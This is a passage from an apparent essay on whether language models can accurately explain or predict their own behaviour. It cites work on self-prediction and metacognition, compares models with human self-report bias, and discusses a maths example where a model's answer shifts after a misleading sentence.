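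This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for hints, where the models also worked only from text and Qwen also did better on Llama. A model's own explanations had the clearest advantages in the tests that fed internal activity directly to the explainer. Access to that activity may help a model that has learned to use it, whereas predictions from text seem to depend mostly on general knowledge of how language models behave.

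In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tests whether models can use knowledge of their own internal states to make better choices, rather than relying on their self-reports. His method borrows from research on animals, which can't describe their thoughts. He finds increasingly strong evidence of some abilities of this kind in leading models released since early 2024. So a model may be able to act on some information about itself, even if it describes itself badly.

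People aren't reliable on these questions either. Zeng and colleagues cite research showing that people's predictions of their own behaviour are systematically biased. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance might later list symptoms that she never consciously checked. Her account of her reasoning would be wrong, but she would still know what measles is, how it spreads and what to do about it. Likewise, a model that can't say which words influenced its answer may still understand the subject.

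In the mathematics example, the failure to predict the change is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.5 understands arithmetic. The change itself is stronger evidence, because a model with a firm grasp of the problem should have kept its correct answer despite one misleading sentence.
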